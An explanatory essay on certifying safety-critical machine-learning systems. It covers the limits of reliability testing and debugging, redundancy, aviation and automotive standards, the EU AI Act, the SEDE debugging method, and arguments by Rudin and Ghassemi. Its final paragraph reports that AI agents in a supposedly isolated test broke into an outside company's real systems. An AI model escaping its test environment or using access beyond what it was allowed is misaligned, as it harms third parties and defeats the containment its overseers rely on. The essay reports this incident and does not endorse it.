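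Testing is more useful where the requirement is less extreme. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, which was allowed to fail in one of every thousand demands. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 successful simulated emergencies would be enough to support the claim that it met this limit, if they were independent and realistic. Statistical testing can therefore be feasible even for a highly critical system, especially if the system acts rarely and has other safeguards behind it.

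*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why finding and fixing faults does not close the gap

Debugging should improve on these figures, because each repair makes the system better. Butler and Finelli examined this argument using data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers repeatedly tested a program and removed the bug behind each failure. The program still failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first bug was removed, and on 0.08 percent after the sixth.

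A curve fitted to these results implies that each repair divides the failure rate by about four. If that continued, 23 repairs would bring the failure rate down to the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. But each repair makes failures rarer, so the next bug takes longer to find. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running time.

Data from real products show the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. Between those two points, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

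High-criticality systems need more than debugging mainly because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of problem reports from nine large software products, which Littlewood reprints. About a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. In the first product, the two classes of faults that appeared most often contained 1.9 percent of the faults but, by the rates in Adams's table, caused about two-thirds of the failures. The rarest third of the faults caused less than 1 percent of the failures.

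In a low-stakes product, engineers can therefore remove most of the trouble by fixing the few faults that users keep meeting, and can leave thousands of others unfixed. Adams concluded that once a product had been in use for some time, the typical user was better off having most newly found defects fixed only if they caused problems, partly because fixes can introduce new errors.

The rare third of faults matters for an aircraft. One failure in 5,000 years is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so if the failure were catastrophic, a single fault of this kind would exceed the aviation limit more than twentyfold. Adams studied conventional software, and faults in neural networks may be distributed differently. But photographs also contain a few common situations and many rare ones, so there is no obvious reason to expect neural networks to be easier.

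Repairs can also make a system worse. Littlewood notes that most models of debugging assume that a fix works, or average over occasional bad ones, whereas the possible harm from one bad fix to a safety-critical program has no upper bound. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the last fix. This seems even more appropriate for a neural network, because retraining may change every parameter. In Alavi's experiments, removing some shortcuts sharply lowered accuracy on pictures where other shortcuts were misleading, so the concern is realistic.

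Engineers often protect against broken hardware by installing three copies and using the majority answer. If each copy gives a wrong answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and the copies fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one answer per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻².

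It is hard to justify assuming that different versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Three networks trained on the same photographs share an even more obvious weakness, because they may all learn the same shortcut.

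A development method's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If the method has succeeded on all of its first ten products, and an observer began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), with n = 10, gives an expected chance of success on the eleventh of 11/12, or about 92 percent.

### What certifiers ask for instead

The aviation limit quoted by Littlewood and Strigini excludes software faults. Since nobody can measure such low failure rates in software, certifiers examine how the manufacturer specified, built and checked the software. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues described how this certification worked for cars, trains and aircraft, and why machine learning fitted the existing standards badly.

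In aviation, engineers start by asking what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, and they grade the severity from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The grade determines the development assurance level, from E to A, and influences the architecture, such as whether the aircraft needs a backup system. The engineers then write requirements, check that they are complete and correct, build the system, and verify that it meets them.

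Traceability connects these steps. In conventional software, an engineer should be able to trace a requirement to its code and tests, and trace a piece of code back to the reason it is there. With a neural network, she can trace a requirement to a dataset and a test but not to particular parameters. Delseny and colleagues identify this as a basic difference between learned components, whose behaviour comes largely from data, and conventional ones, whose behaviour comes from instructions.

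This makes the data part of the evidence. An applicant should define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them. That may be feasible for mammograms taken with a controlled procedure, because the images vary in a limited number of ways. Delseny and colleagues consider it uncertain or even impossible for street scenes. They suggest limiting the consequences of errors instead, with redundant components, ways to recover, and monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

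Monitors and backups are most useful if they fail for different reasons from the network. A radar system that brakes for any large object ahead does not need to recognise a pedestrian, so it is unlikely to share a vision network's shortcuts. The two may still not be fully independent, since heavy rain could affect both, but the radar is a better safeguard than a second network trained on the same pictures.

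Car safety standards distinguish broken components from components that work as designed but are not good enough. ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic systems. A second standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers cases such as a camera system that has no defect but cannot interpret an unusual scene. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. The goal is to reduce the unsafe ones, including those engineers have not yet discovered. Debugging can make an unknown scenario known, but engineers still have to make it safe and estimate the risk from the scenarios that remain unknown.

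Where feasible, formal verification avoids the problem of sampling by covering every input in a range. For example, suppose the small network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) must output a value between 0.5 and 1 whenever x is between 0.5 and 2. For such x, 1 − x lies between −1 and 0.5. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so its result lies between 0 and 0.5, and the output lies between 0.5 and 1. This proves, without any testing, that the network meets the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

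The same approach takes a lot of computation for large networks, and someone must first state the requirement mathematically, which nobody can do for, say, which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes and that they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that engineers must design a life-critical system for verification from the start, or formal methods will not be tractable.

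### The role of explanations in certification

Delseny and colleagues see two main uses for explanations in certification. Explanations could help an authority understand a design and help a pilot or driver control the system. The first use would require evidence that the explanation itself is correct, and Delseny and colleagues found in 2021 that concrete methods for producing such evidence were lacking. The later experiments with planted faults have not solved that problem.

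The second use depends on how much time the person has. If an automated car hands control back to its driver, she has seconds to understand the problem and what she can do. A heat map of the last frame would probably distract her. Delseny and colleagues conclude that she needs to understand the system's function and limits more than the precise relation between its inputs and outputs.

Permission to operate a fully autonomous system depends on strong guarantees about its behaviour, and explanations become useful mainly after an accident. Investigators then want to know what caused the failure and whether it was limited to one odd reflection or would happen in front of any wet road. An explanation of what caused one failure is not enough to judge a repair if it doesn't show when else the system would fail.

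Explanations could also support one of three general properties the US Federal Aviation Administration had proposed for certification. This property requires that any part of a system not needed for its intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. A latent that responds to source tags would be such a part. Finding one would be a good reason to withhold approval, but failing to find one would not show that the network has none.

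### European rules in 2026

Since the white paper, European authorities and standards bodies have written guidance specifically for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second edition of its concept paper on the subject in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous ones. Applicants have to define the operating conditions, manage the data, and verify both the training process and the trained model. The agency distinguishes explanations for developers and accident investigators from those for the people operating the system. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which would give applicants a firmer basis than a concept paper.

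The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (the full SOTIF standard, from 2022) to components that use AI. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, set requirements for the datasets, analyse possible errors, and collect the evidence in an assurance argument. They also monitor the component after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary standard and not a law, though customers and regulators can ask for it.

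The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess credit, to manage risks throughout the system's life, govern data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, enable human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars and aircraft are largely outside the Act's direct duties because the EU intends to build the requirements into the separate laws for those sectors.

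The Act gives explanations a fairly small role. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. In Biecek and Samek's terms, these are mostly BLUE explanations, for people who receive or use a decision. Under the Act, engineers do not have to debug with heat maps, and a heat map does not count as proof of safety. Engineers may well use explanations to meet the duties on risk and data, but they need other evidence to show that they have met them.

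### SEDE: debugging inside a safety process

In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) present a debugging method for safety-critical systems. They developed it with IEE Sensing, which makes car sensors, and tested it on networks that estimate the position of a driver's head or locate points on a face. Carmakers can use such networks to detect a drowsy driver.

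The SOTIF standard calls for engineers to identify the events that trigger hazardous behaviour. Engineers usually do this by looking through the pictures on which a network failed for what they have in common. With pictures of drivers, for example, they can easily notice that the heads are turned but miss that the light also has to come from a certain angle for the network to fail. A method called SEDE instead produces an explicit rule that describes what the pictures have in common.

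It starts with real test pictures on which the network failed. An earlier tool by some of the same researchers, HUDD, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the network's output. It then groups pictures with similar contributions, assuming that these failures have a common cause. HUDD resembles SpRAy but can use any of the network's internal layers, where irrelevant details such as the background may matter less.

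Next, a search program adjusts the settings of a simulator, such as the angles of the head and the light, to produce pictures that belong to the same group. The program keeps the pictures as varied as possible, because an irrelevant feature they all shared, such as every simulated driver having blue eyes, could look like a cause. Further searches produce pictures in the group that make the network fail, and similar pictures that do not make it fail.

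A rule-learning program then compares the failing and passing pictures and describes the difference in terms of the simulator's settings. In an example from Fahmy and colleagues, a network cannot estimate where a driver is looking if her head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from above 45 degrees, which leaves both eyes barely visible and in shadow.

An engineer can use such a rule to estimate how often the hazard will occur. Suppose drivers turn their heads that far in 2 percent of frames, and the light is that high in 10 percent of those. The combination then occurs in 0.2 percent of frames, and if the network is wrong in 80 percent of them, the combination causes errors in 0.16 percent of all frames. The engineer can decide whether that rate is acceptable, add a monitor that ignores the network when the head is turned too far, or state in the requirements that the system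 does not work under these conditions. A heat map alone isn't enough for any of these steps, because it doesn't show how often the situation will arise.

She can also have the simulator produce more pictures that satisfy the rule and retrain the network on them. In the tests, accuracy fell by up to 80 percent in the regions the rules described. Retraining improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, though the typical gain may be smaller.

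SEDE's explanations lead to testable claims, because each rule predicts where the network will fail and new images can contradict it. But the method has limits that matter for safety. It starts from failures in the test set, so it will usually miss a hazard that occurs in one of ten million frames. Its rules can include only features that the simulator controls. If the network fails on drivers with long fringes and the simulator cannot change hair, the rule will omit the real cause or give something associated with it instead. A retrained network also needs to be verified again. SEDE makes known hazards easier to describe and reduce, but evidence about unknown hazards has to come from elsewhere in the safety process.

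### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this work by using an interpretable model instead of a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches on 90 percent of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which ones.

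She also disputes that understandable models must be less accurate. She reports that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful data. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one may be simple.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. In data from a Florida county, three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest.

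An engineer who inspects a black box case by case has little chance of seeing a fault that affects one case in ten million. If the model consists of three rules, she can read all of it and check every path, including paths that almost no cases follow. This is a much better reason to prefer interpretable models in critical systems than the claim that people trust them more.

People can read a model and still miss its faults. Six of the eleven data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had an additive model whose curves show exactly how it works, yet participants overlooked most of the data problems they weren't prompted to look for. The three rules also predict arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the labels are faulty, and reading the rules won't reveal it.

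The argument is also much weaker for images. A person can understand a rule about age, but a short list of rules about pixels will not recognise a pedestrian. Rudin's group has developed image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, to make their reasoning easier to follow. However, these networks still compare learned features, and a person can misread why a network rates two patches as similar. Biecek and Samek's reply that debugging belongs above all in high-stakes work is therefore most persuasive where nobody has a good enough interpretable model. Where such a model exists, as it does for many credit or court data, an engineer needs a good reason to choose a black box and then debug it.

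### Ghassemi's case for validation in medicine

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that a doctor can use explanations to judge whether to trust a model's answer for a particular patient. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and the heat map highlights part of one lung. The doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to a cloudy area, the edge of the heart, or a medically meaningless detail of the image. People tend to assume that the model's reason was the one they would have given.

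For medical models, one recommendation is to rely on thorough validation across several hospitals and patient groups rather than on explanations. Medicine already does this with drugs. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because they had good evidence that it worked.

The fraud experiment supports their doubts about single decisions, since explanations made the analysts more certain but not more accurate. It concerned money, not illness, but the participants were professionals doing their usual task. Doctors may still want to know the reasons for an answer so they can weigh them against information the model doesn't have, such as an old injury. A heat map helps very little with that, though a model that listed its reasons in medical terms might do better if the list accurately reflected how it reached the answer.

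A more serious reply is that validation can mislead. Spurious signals can be common to several hospitals, as they were for the COVID-19 X-ray detectors, so a model can pass a test at another hospital for the wrong reasons. Validation can also miss rare errors. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a serious error, the true rate may still be one in a thousand.

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful to developers and auditors who examine a model's behaviour across many patients, so their position is compatible with debugging. An engineer can use heat maps to look for side markers before a clinical trial, and the hospital can base its decision on the trial. Removing any markers she finds makes the trial more likely to succeed, but patients do not depend on her finding every fault.

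### When the stakes change

A test result applies to a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody can calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. The harm from an error can also change. If an employer started using the photo tagger to sort job applicants by their pictures, the parameters would be the same, but a wrong tag could cost someone a job, and the applicant might never find out.

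Under the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer could not rely on the tagger having been good enough for holiday pictures, and would need new requirements, data and tests.

Stakes can also change without anyone deciding to change the use. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, in July. The testers had expected any errors to stay inside the test.
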